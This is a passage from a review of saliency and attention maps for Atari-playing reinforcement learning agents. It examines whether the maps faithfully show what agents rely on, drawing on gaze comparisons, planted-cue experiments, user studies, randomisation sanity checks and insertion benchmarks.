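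Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, point out a visible effect of this mixing. In Mott and colleagues' maps of Space Invaders, the attention on the enemies is shifted to the top left in one map and to the bottom left in another. Pham and Cangelosi's own agent uses filters that don't overlap before the attention layer, so each weight belongs to one patch of the screen. They trained it on all 57 games and judged by eye that its maps were sharp and accurate. A map that closely fits an object is easier to read, but the fit isn't evidence that the agent uses the object.

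Even with no mixing, a high weight doesn't mean a large contribution, because the answer depends on the values as well. Suppose a frame of Space Invaders had only three cells: an empty spot in front of the ship, a bullet and the score display. If their keys match the query with strengths of 3, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. If one of the numbers in their values is 0.1, 4 and 0, the answer for that number is

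$$0.844 \times 0.1 + 0.114 \times 4 + 0.042 \times 0 = 0.54$$

The map is bright over the empty spot, but 84 per cent of the answer comes from the bullet. Removing weights below a tenth of the largest would not expose the problem, because the bullet's weight, at 14 per cent of the largest, would remain.

The later layers may also suppress what they receive. If the LSTM multiplies a number in the answer by zero, it doesn't matter which cell that number came from. In Nikulin and colleagues' main design, the next layer has separate parameters for each cell, so it can cancel an attention weight that is always high by multiplying that cell's features by a small number.

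If attention weights must add up to 1, the network has to put them somewhere even when the agent needs nothing from the screen. *VAT* (2025) reports attention that "sinks" into irrelevant background in a robot-control network. A steady bright spot on empty space in an Atari game could be a place the agent watches for something to appear, or just a place where unneeded attention collects, and the map would look the same in both cases.

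A stricter option is to filter the image before it reaches the network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) does this with masks based on the game's objects, so whatever the masks remove cannot influence the agent. The masks don't show how the agent uses the remaining objects, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) found that object-based inputs helped mainly against visual changes and did not fully remove shortcuts.

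### The same dispute over language models

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested some of these objections on language networks that weight the words of a text, for example to decide whether a film review is positive. They argued that if the weights explain the output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the output.

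Jain and Wallace found that attention weights in text models did not consistently match gradients. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.37 when a recurrent layer mixed the words before the attention layer, and about 0.65 when the network processed each word separately. They also searched for very different weights that would leave the output almost unchanged, and often found them. In one negative review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the verdict.

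Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search treated the attention weights as independent of the network, when a trained part of the network computes them. Jain and Wallace had found new weights for each text separately, without showing that any single model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to imitate the original model's outputs while using different attention weights, and succeeded on several tasks.

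Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the attention weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.91 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.86 with equal weights and 0.70 with the imitator's, so the original weights carried information about which words matter. But on some other tasks, giving every word equal weight in the original model hardly lowered its score, so the attention there could not explain much. They concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

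*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommended saliency methods to anyone who wants faithful explanations, because they are designed for that purpose. This advice helps less with Atari agents, where saliency methods have problems of their own. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, considered the debate unlikely to be resolved soon. Some current work on reinforcement learning is cautious as a result. For example, *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) presents its attention maps "strictly as a qualitative sanity check".

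Mott and colleagues' vision network mixes locations much as the recurrent layer mixes words, so the weaker correlation is the more relevant warning for their maps. Pham and Cangelosi's separate patches resemble the case where agreement was better. In their closest experiment to the equal-weights test, Mott and colleagues trained agents whose queries did not depend on the state of play. The median score over seven games fell from 541 to 275 per cent of human level. Queries that respond to the state of play evidently help the agent, but this result doesn't establish what any particular bright spot on a map means.

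### Comparison with human gaze

Another way to judge a map is to check whether it is bright where a skilled player looks. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, did this for ordinary PPO agents, using blur maps. The gaze data came from Atari-HEAD, which contains eye-tracking recordings of people who played almost frame by frame and so had time to look around. Because agents get into situations that good players avoid, Guo and colleagues trained a network on the recordings to predict where a person would look on any frame.

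They trained five agents on each of six games, averaged the five agents' maps and compared the averages with predicted gaze on 100 frames per game. They used two measures, the ordinary correlation coefficient and a Kullback–Leibler divergence that mainly penalises a map for being dark where people look. They added the divergence because people can keep track of things without looking at them, so an agent's extra bright areas need not be mistakes.

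The average correlation was 0.170 before training and 0.320 after it, compared with 0.562 between predicted and recorded gaze. More than half of the final resemblance was therefore already present in networks with random weights. Guo and colleagues note that untrained networks already respond to visually conspicuous features, which may also attract people's eyes.

During training, the maps' resemblance to human gaze rose and fell with the score, with an average correlation of 0.81. Training improves both, so it may explain this correlation. Across agents trained by other algorithms, the correlation was 0.63. Nikulin and colleagues compared the built-in maps of five designs with human gaze data from Atari-HEAD and found that none clearly matched best. In Breakout, the design with the highest score had the weakest match with human gaze.

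A map that resembles human gaze is plausible, but the resemblance is not evidence that the highlighted areas influence the agent's actions. The map of the speck-detecting Pong network described earlier would be bright over the ball, where a person looks, even though the ball's position has no effect on the network's moves.

Gaze is also an incomplete record of the information people use. Krauss and Yairi (2026), in *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making*, trained networks to predict players' actions in 20 Atari games. Removing everything far from the point of gaze reduced the networks' advantage over always guessing the most common action by 35 to 44 per cent, while removing the gaze data reduced it by only 2 to 3 per cent. The comparison is uneven, because removing the gaze data leaves the whole picture in place, but it suggests that players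 act on a good deal that they aren't looking at.

An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, Krauss and Yairi (2025) masked the input of agents in six games. Agents that received only the features that best predict human actions did about as well as agents that received the full input, and significantly better than agents whose masks followed gaze.

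Gaze data can still help in training. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) used it to steer agents away from misleading cues as they learned to imitate people, and the agents performed better in Atari games.

Comparing agents' maps with human gaze can also suggest where to look for faults. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps resembled human gaze less than usual just before agents lost a life, so Guo and colleagues inferred that the agents were failing to pick out the enemies. In Ms. Pac-Man, the resemblance was greater than usual before a death, so they inferred that the agents had detected the ghost but chosen a bad move. However, the ghost is next to the player just before a collision, so two maps that both cover the player will overlap on the ghost as well. Guo and colleagues recommend treating such findings as hypotheses and testing them by manipulating the game's state.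 Here, one could move the ghost and see whether the agent changes course.

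## What have researchers concluded from these maps?

The main argument for saliency maps is that two agents can play alike for different reasons, which scores and videos may not reveal. Greydanus and colleagues wanted explanations that came from the agent's own network and that people with no training in machine learning could follow. They used their blur maps to study the strategies of strong agents, the mistakes of weak ones, and agents deliberately trained to win for the wrong reasons.

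### Kill shots, aiming and tunnels

The strong agents played Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout well above human level. Greydanus and colleagues made saliency videos of 2,000 frames each, watched them and noted what stood out.

Greydanus and colleagues concluded from saliency maps that the Pong agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because Pong is deterministic, and that it had overfitted to the game's built-in opponent. The agent beat that opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. As the ball approached, the map was bright over the agent's own paddle and almost dark elsewhere, even over the ball. Once the kill shot was on its way, the map was bright only around the ball. The researchers had previously thought, from watching ordinary video, that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the court and then aimed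 for the top.

The finding would be valuable if correct, but the reasoning behind it is loose. Greydanus and colleagues say the map is dark over the ball because the ball's path is predictable, so the agent needn't keep checking it. But the map is bright over the ball after the kill shot, when its path is just as predictable. They explain this by saying that neither paddle can now affect the outcome. Each explanation is reasonable, but together they could account for almost any map. The map could also be dark over the ball because the agent remembered its position from earlier frames. Playing the agent against a different opponent would have tested the conclusion directly.

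Greydanus and colleagues wanted to know whether the Space Invaders agent fired into crowds of aliens or picked out individual ones. The policy map highlighted one alien, the agent shot at it, and the value map highlighted the same alien in the run-up to the reward. The researchers called this "a sophisticated aiming strategy". The sequence fits aiming, but it would also fit an agent that fires whenever an alien is in line with its ship, because that alien would matter to the policy and its coming destruction would matter to the value.

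In Breakout, Greydanus et al. expected the likely sites for a tunnel to be bright from early in the game. Instead, the value map was fairly dark in one frame, but 20 frames later it was bright over the far left of the wall and stayed bright there for 70 frames. They described the agent as entering a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. The value map shows what affects the agent's estimate of future reward, not its choice of action, so this evidence doesn't establish that the agent steers the ball there.

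### Learning agents and failing agents

Greydanus and colleagues also compared copies of each agent saved every ten million frames during training. In Breakout, the early maps were diffuse. Later, the policy map highlighted the ball and paddle, and the value map highlighted the corner where the agent digs its tunnel. In Space Invaders, the maps of half-trained agents highlighted the shield in front of the ship, while those of finished agents highlighted individual targets. In Pong, the maps shifted slightly towards the ball, which counts somewhat against the claim that the finished agent hardly attends to it.

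All these maps used frames from games played by the fully trained agents. An untrained Breakout agent would rarely reach a frame with a half-dug tunnel, so its map may be diffuse partly because the frame is unfamiliar.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* quantifies a similar comparison for six training runs in Breakout. It divides the average relevance of the pixels in the ball, the paddle and the tunnel by the average for the whole frame. The emphasis moved from the ball to the paddle and then to the tunnel, which the paper presents as strategic behaviour unfolding. Using six runs makes it less likely that this shift was an accident. But the maps explain a whole Q-value, so the tunnel may be bright just because it raises the expected score.

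Maps have arguably been more useful for agents that play badly or strangely. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents had maps that were bright over corridors and dark over the ghosts. Greydanus and colleagues then checked the reward and found that the agents lost no points when a ghost caught them. In Pinball, the relevance maps of a high-scoring agent were dark over the flippers throughout the game. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* reports that the agent never used the flippers and instead nudged the table so that the ball kept passing over a scoring switch. A record of the agent's actions would have revealed this too, but the map gave the researchers a reason to look at how it played.

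### The hint-pixel experiment

Nobody knew beforehand what the agent relied on in any of these cases, so Greydanus and colleagues created a case where they did know. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, one for each action, and in each frame lit the pixel for the action that a strong expert agent ranked highest.

Greydanus and colleagues then trained new agents to predict the expert's action. One group, the overfit agents, received correct hints. A control group received random values in the same pixels, so these agents had to learn from the game itself. Training stopped after 3 million frames, when every agent scored at or above human level. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the groups' saliency maps clearly differed in all three games. The overfit agents' maps were bright over the hints.

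Planting a cue is a fair test because the experimenters know which pixels reveal the answer, whereas this is disputed for an ordinary agent. The control group matters because a method that highlights anything small and bright would have highlighted the hint pixels for both groups. Training on correct hints makes an agent very likely to use them, but the experimenters could have confirmed this by scrambling the hints during play and checking whether the score collapsed.

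Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them. They asked which agent had the more robust strategy, and the correct answer was the control agent.

| | Can't tell | Overfit agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with saliency maps | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

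The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may come from a second look. A group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown how much of it did.

The students also said what they thought each agent mainly used. The maps helped them much more with the overfit agent, which cheated, than with the control agent, which played properly. For the overfit agent, 67.7 per cent chose the ball when they had only the video, and the same share chose the hint pixels once they had the maps. For the control agent, the share choosing the ball fell from 41.9 to 32.3 per cent. Greydanus and colleagues suggest that this was because its maps were bright over several objects at once.

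### From planted cues to unknown ones

Hint pixels are easy to detect with a saliency map because they sit by themselves at the edge of the screen, so blurring them removes the hint without affecting anything else. They also have no role in the game, so anyone who sees a bright spot there knows that something is wrong. A cue that an agent picks up by accident may be harder to recognize. If a Pong agent relies on its opponent's paddle, for example, a bright spot over that paddle looks reasonable.

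Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this problem in image classifiers. They trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs in which an artificial cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) identified one of the classes. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to pictures of other classes and checked that the network switched its answer more than 85 per cent of the time.

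When researchers knew what the cue was, they could use saliency maps to confirm that a network relied on the tag or the stripes, but the maps worked less well for the blurred background. The maps also sometimes highlighted cues that a network did not use. When the researchers looked only at pictures without the cue, as someone unaware of it might, the maps did not reliably distinguish the faulty networks from the sound ones.

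Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge whether a dog classifier was fit for use. None of the explanation methods they tried helped people who had not been warned about possible cues. Saliency maps were not effective even for people who had been warned. The only method that helped them tests the network for a concept the user names in advance, and it worked only for visible cues.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes such a general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues. Its evidence comes from comparing explanations of networks that rely on a cue with explanations of networks that don't. Someone with a single Atari agent usually can't make this comparison, because they have no agent that is free of the cue.

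A better counterexample gave *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* its title, which refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. In a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in a corner that had gone unnoticed. One classifier's maps were bright over the tag. Removing the tag weakened the classifier's prediction of "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a car changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

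Nobody planted this cue, so maps can reveal shortcuts that people weren't looking for. But the tag, like the hint pixels, was small, separate from the subject and obviously irrelevant. A second classifier relied on the padding at the edges of aeroplane pictures, which was usually plain blue sky. The researchers missed this when inspecting the maps by hand, and found it only when a program sorted the maps into clusters.

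### Do maps help people understand agents?

Other user studies set harder tasks than spotting one conspicuous fault. Iyer and colleagues showed 40 people short clips of a Ms. Pac-Man agent and asked them to predict its next move. People who saw object maps after the clip were right 58.0 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for people who saw screenshots instead, and the difference was not significant. The maps helped in some situations. At one junction, the agent could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Three-quarters of the screenshot group expected it to go for the cherry, while 60 per cent of the map group correctly predicted that it would go down. In another situation, the screenshot group did better.

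Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, used their own simple strategy game to test 124 people with no background in AI. At each of 14 points in the game, participants predicted which target the agent would attack, then saw what it did. Some saw saliency maps, some saw bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected, some saw both, and some neither. At the end, the participants described how the agent worked.

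People who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. The evidence for the maps alone was weaker. Comparing everyone who saw maps with everyone who didn't gave a p-value of 0.086, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the maps had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time. The explanations did not make people's predictions better as the game went on, and at three of the 14 points the people with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best. Anderson and colleagues also told participants that a saliency map is "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which encourages the disputed view that the maps show what the agent attends to.

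The most relevant study for Atari is *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (2021), by Huber, Weitz and colleagues. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards: one for the normal score, one only for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. They then showed 133 people short videos of the agents. Some videos contained randomly chosen scenes, and others contained varied scenes in which the choice of action mattered most, judged by the gap between the two highest Q-values. Half the videos of each kind had saliency maps, made with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

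Participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, and chose the better player from each pair of agents.

| Scenes | Saliency maps | Score for picking important objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of scenes made much more difference than the maps. None of the improvements from adding maps was statistically significant, although the rise from 54 to 65 per cent came close (p = 0.062). Among people shown the important scenes, those who also saw maps wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies (p = 0.088) and more often mentioned that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. The maps did not help people work out what each agent was trying to achieve.

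People misread the maps, which was part of the problem. In pilot studies, some thought widely scattered bright areas showed a good agent considering a lot of information, when the agent had not yet learned what was important. The 19 participants with training in AI seemed to benefit more from the maps, but there were too few of them to be sure.

The scoring was also imperfect because nobody knows for certain which objects an agent relies on. Two of the researchers wrote the answer key, and it partly reflected their view of where the agents focused. A participant could gain points for naming Pac-Man because the map was bright there, whether or not the agent relied on him.

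Studies of other explanations and other networks reached similar conclusions. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found that people learned from the maps about some features an image classifier was sensitive to, but that the maps helped them very little in predicting its answers on new images. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested altered game pictures on which an agent would have acted differently. These pictures helped people understand the agents' strategies, but people found them less satisfying than saliency maps. How much people like an explanation is therefore a poor guide to how much they learn from it. Some studies still mainly measure approval. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), participants said whether a map matched their own understanding and seemed reasonable.

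Studies with people are rare in explainable AI research. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI, of which 128 included such a study.

Poor results in user studies weaken the claim that saliency maps make agents understandable to non-experts. They don't show that the maps misrepresent the network, because an accurate map can still confuse people.

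### Forty-six claims and three tests

Researchers seldom check their interpretations of saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues examined 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods for game-playing agents, and found 46 claims in 11 of the papers that used maps as evidence about an agent. All 46 claims treated bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three came with any further evidence.

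Of the 46 claims, 17 come from a single paper by Yang and colleagues (2018), so they are not an even sample of the field. But the lack of testing extends beyond that paper. Eight claims come from Greydanus and colleagues, including those about the kill shot, aiming and tunnelling, and none had its own test. The hint-pixel experiment tested whether the method could find a known cue, not what they inferred from the maps of their ordinary agents.

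Some of the claims are hard to test. Yang and colleagues noticed that in Enduro, where the player must overtake a set number of cars, the bright area moved from the cars to the counter when 13 cars were left. They wrote that "the agent celebrates in advance". No observation would count against this claim, because it doesn't imply that the agent would act any differently if it weren't celebrating.

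Other claims could be tested, but nobody had done so. One paper reports that in Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, the agent "correctly ignores" a line of distant cars. Researchers could test this by removing those cars and checking whether the agent acts differently.

Annasamy and Sycara (2019) tested the claims they made from their maps. The maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet next to a route it had followed in training. The agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, they turned a formation of enemies upside down, and the agent repeated its old attack and failed. Rupprecht and colleagues (2018) tested a Seaquest agent after visualisations suggested it had not learned to surface for air. They ran more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation rather than collisions.

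According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studies still typically make saliency maps for one agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye.

### A template for testable claims

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in the same form:

$$\text{concepts } X \text{ are salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } R, \text{ resulting in behaviour } B$$

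$X$ is a set of things a person can identify on the screen, $R$ is what the network is supposed to have learned about them, and $B$ is something the agent does over many frames. For Breakout, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and as a result it moves the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues used the template to set up their own experiments on Breakout and Amidar.

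The template can make some vague claims testable. One paper in the survey says that a diver in Seaquest, whom the player should rescue, is "misunderstood as an enemy and being shot at". Atrey and colleagues cite this as unfalsifiable, because it is unclear what would refute a "misunderstanding". In their template, the claim could be that divers are salient, so the agent has learned a single representation for divers and enemies and therefore shoots at both. One could test this by putting a diver and an enemy in the same place in otherwise identical games. If the agent fires at the enemy far more often, the claim is false.

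A claim in this form makes predictions about both the map and the agent's behaviour, and one prediction can hold when the other fails. Atrey and colleagues reason that moving the tunnel doesn't change what the agent has learned, so the bright area should move with the tunnel. If the claim is true, the agent should also start hitting the ball towards the new tunnel. If the agent does this but the bright area doesn't move, the agent does aim at tunnels and the map is a poor guide to what it is doing. If the bright area moves but the agent's play stays the same, the map responds to tunnels but the agent doesn't aim at them. An experiment that measures only the map therefore can't show whether the claim about behaviour is true.

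## Do the maps reflect what the network has learned and uses?

Two common tests check a saliency map without changing the game. In a randomisation test, researchers replace a network's trained weights with random numbers and see whether the map changes. In a deletion or insertion test, they remove or restore pixels in order of saliency and track the network's output.

### Resetting the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the randomisation test for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Everything a network has learned is stored in its weights, so if a method draws nearly the same map with random weights, the map can't reflect what the network learned. They randomised the weights of a large photograph classifier one block at a time, from the output layer downwards, and drew a new map after each step.

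Plain gradient maps changed a lot. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative derivatives on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients averages derivatives between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. The outline of a bird stayed visible in its map after several resets, and anyone judging by eye would have thought the map had barely changed. But the signs of the pixel scores had changed, so the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately.

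Some methods multiply each derivative by the pixel's brightness, so a map can look sensible even when the network's weights are random. Where the picture is black, the product is zero whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues saw this most clearly with handwritten digits on a black background. Many Atari screens also have black backgrounds, so the ball, paddle and bricks of Breakout would stand out in such a map even if the network were untrained.

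Convolutional networks also pick out edges before any training. Consider a network with a single random filter $w$ of 3 by 3 pixels, which sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The derivative of its output $f$ with respect to the brightness $x_p$ of pixel $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{d} w_d\, a_{p-d}$$

where $d$ runs over the filter's nine cells, counted from its centre, and $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly coloured area, the filter responds either at all nine positions around the pixel or at none, so every pixel gets the same derivative. Near an edge it responds at some positions and not others, and the derivative changes. The map therefore traces the outlines of objects, although the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues found that an ordinary edge detector, which involves no network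 at all, produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. On an Atari screen, most things with an edge are game objects, so a map of edges can easily pass for a map of what matters.

### Disputes over the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depends on the task as well as the method. For example, a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map of a trained network would highlight it, and a map of a random network may highlight it too. The similarity of the two maps is then no evidence against the method.

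Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which they knew the correct map and expected it to differ from an untrained network's map. In one task, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed. They concluded that comparing maps from trained and random networks, when done carefully, may be too weak a test to separate good methods from bad ones.

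Pong is more like the digit than the espresso, because its screen shows little besides the ball, the paddles and the score. A good agent may need most of what is on the screen, so trained and untrained agents could have similar maps even if the method is sound. In a crowded game such as Ms. Pac-Man, similar maps would be more reason to doubt the method.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that randomisation and deletion tests disagreed. Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation did badly on randomisation but clearly beat plain gradients in a deletion test that blurred patches of the image in order of saliency.

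Noise explains part of this disagreement. Researchers often compare maps with a measure called structural similarity, which includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between matching patches of maps $A$ and $B$, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so they count as almost completely different. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would get a near-perfect score. Gradient maps are noisy, and this may explain some of their good results.

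The order of the resets also matters. Resetting only the top layers leaves the bottom layers unchanged. If the bottom layers don't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on it, whatever the weights above, so a faithful map should be dark there before and after the reset. Binder and colleagues therefore argue that a faithful map should keep part of its pattern when only the top layers are reset.

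Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. In one version, they averaged each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, which made gradient methods look worse. In the other, they did not compare maps at all. They measured how complex a map is, using the entropy $\xi$ of its pixel scores, and calculated the relative increase when all the weights became random:

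$$\frac{\xi(\text{map with random weights}) - \xi(\text{original map})}{\xi(\text{original map})}$$

On this measure, guided backpropagation overtook plain gradients, reversing the 2018 finding. The maps from all ten methods changed at least somewhat with the weights, so every method passed if the test is treated as pass or fail. But all ten scored poorly in absolute terms, and in some settings at least one scored below a random map. Hedström and colleagues then rated the reliability of the original test and both revisions at between 0.52 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

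*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) also shows that two failing methods can pass after a small change, which is to take account of the gradients for every label instead of just the chosen one. None of these critics disputes that a map should depend on the network it explains, but their evidence counts against using the randomisation test to rank methods, or to dismiss a method based on one task and one measure of similarity.

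### Five kinds of map for four Atari agents

Huber and colleagues applied both kinds of test to Atari agents in their benchmark, published in its final form in 2022. They trained a DQN on each of four games and tested the maps on 1,000 states from each game. The agents play Breakout and Space Invaders very well, and Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite badly.

All five methods in the benchmark perturb the picture. SARFA and the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues were made for game-playing agents, while the other three come from image classification. Occlusion sensitivity covers one small square at a time with a plain colour and records the effect on the chosen action's Q-value. RISE applies many random masks, each covering many parts of the screen, and scores a pixel highly if the Q-value tends to be high when that pixel is visible. LIME divides the frame into patches of similar pixels, blacks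 out random combinations of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the Q-value from the patches that remain. Huber and colleagues used three different programs to divide the frame for LIME.

The randomisation test reset the layers from the output downwards and compared the new maps with the originals using three measures of similarity. It also compared each original with the negative of the new map, so that a map that had only switched sign would count as unchanged. Most methods depended on the weights about as much as the best gradient methods in the 2018 study.

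LIME's maps stayed very similar on the measure that compares the direction of edges. This is probably an artefact, because LIME uses the same patches before and after the reset, so the edges between them stay in the same places. LIME did well on the other two measures.

The blur method had a more serious problem, because its maps changed little when Huber and colleagues reset the output layer, which turns the network's internal activity into the Q-values that determine the action. Replacing the blur with black made no real difference, but changing the scoring formula to measure only the chosen action's Q-value made the maps depend far more on the output layer.

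Huber and colleagues suggest that the original formula, which adds up the squared changes in all the outputs, picks up a general disturbance. A short calculation supports them. Suppose blurring a patch changes the activity of the last hidden layer by $\Delta h$, and the output layer has independent random weights with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. With $n$ actions, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a (\Delta Q_a)^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,\sigma^2\,\lVert \Delta h \rVert^2$$

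With a random output layer, the map shows on average how strongly each blur disturbs the hidden layer. If the trained agent's map looks much the same, it may show little more than that. The change in a single Q-value behaves differently, because with random weights it is as likely to be positive as negative. Greydanus and colleagues studied agents that produced logits instead of Q-values, but they used the same formula, so the concern probably applies to their policy maps too.

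### Restoring the frame in order of saliency

Huber and colleagues chose insertion for the second test because they considered deletion too similar to the way perturbation methods make their maps. They started with a frame of all black or all random pixels, then restored the original pixels 84 at a time (about 1.2 per cent of the frame), most salient first, and recorded the network's output after each step. If a map ranks the pixels well, the output should rise early, giving a large area under the curve.

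They also had to decide which output to record, since a Q-value combines the value of the state with the preference for an action. They used two measures. For the state's value, they took the Q-value of the chosen action and divided it by its value on the real frame. For the preference, they estimated the advantage by subtracting the average Q-value of all $n$ actions:

$$A(s,\hat a) \approx Q(s,\hat a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a} Q(s,a)$$

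If restoring the score display raises every Q-value equally, the Q-value measure rises but the advantage stays the same.

The table gives the average areas when the test started from a black frame. The first number in each cell is for the Q-value and the second for the advantage, and higher is better.

| Method | Ms. Pac-Man | Breakout | Frostbite | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (black squares) | 3.08 / 1.23 | 3.16 / 0.02 | 5.65 / 0.59 | 1.01 / 0.28 |
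| Blur method | 0.66 / 0.15 | 3.04 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.20 | 0.73 / 0.26 |
| SARFA (black patches) | 0.83 / 1.70 | 1.97 / 0.53 | 1.53 / 1.22 | 0.74 / 0.59 |
| RISE | 1.01 / 0.21 | 3.39 / 0.29 | 2.40 / 0.25 | 0.89 / 0.21 |
| LIME (Felzenszwalb) | 2.83 / 0.64 | 7.48 / 0.24 | 2.71 / 0.26 | 1.02 / 0.24 |
| LIME (Quickshift) | 2.49 / 0.94 | 5.80 / 0.24 | 5.12 / 0.28 | 1.08 / 0.25 |
| LIME (SLIC) | 2.47 / 0.67 | 6.12 / 0.71 | 3.25 / 0.26 | 1.11 / 0.29 |
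| Random map | 0.53 / 0.06 | 2.13 / 0.07 | 0.51 / 0.16 | 0.56 / 0.13 |

SARFA scored highest for the advantage in three games, and a version of LIME scored highest in Breakout. For the Q-value, occlusion scored highest in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, and versions of LIME scored highest in the other two games. Methods that did well on one measure did not always do well on the other. In Breakout, SARFA scored below a random map for the Q-value, and occlusion scored below a random map for the advantage. The blur method scored only slightly above a random map for the Q-value in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite.

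The occlusion score averages 3.08 across the 1,000 states, with a standard deviation of 3.2, so the method that is best on average may do badly on a particular frame.

### The colour of the missing pixels

The ranking also depended on what the test put in place of the missing pixels. Starting from random pixels instead of black ones, none of the methods in the table beat a random map for the advantage in Frostbite or Space Invaders. Huber and colleagues then made new maps using grey squares for occlusion and blurred patches for SARFA. The results for Ms. Pac-Man almost reversed:

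| Method | Q-value, black start | Q-value, random start | Advantage, black start | Advantage, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black patches | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred patches | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

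A map made with black squares did well when the test used black pixels, but did worse than a random map when it didn't. RISE came closest to acceptable results on everything, but scored well below the best method for each purpose. Huber and colleagues concluded that none of the methods can identify the most relevant part of the screen in general. Each shows something narrower, such as which objects' presence affects the choice of action, so Huber and colleagues advise researchers to decide what they want to know before choosing a method.

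Deletion and insertion tests have a weakness, because the half-black frames they produce are as unnatural as the altered frames that perturbation methods use. If a map and a test both rely on black pixels, their agreement may only show that the network reacts consistently to black patches. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes gave a completely black or random frame a higher value than the real one, which makes the curve between the two frames hard to interpret.

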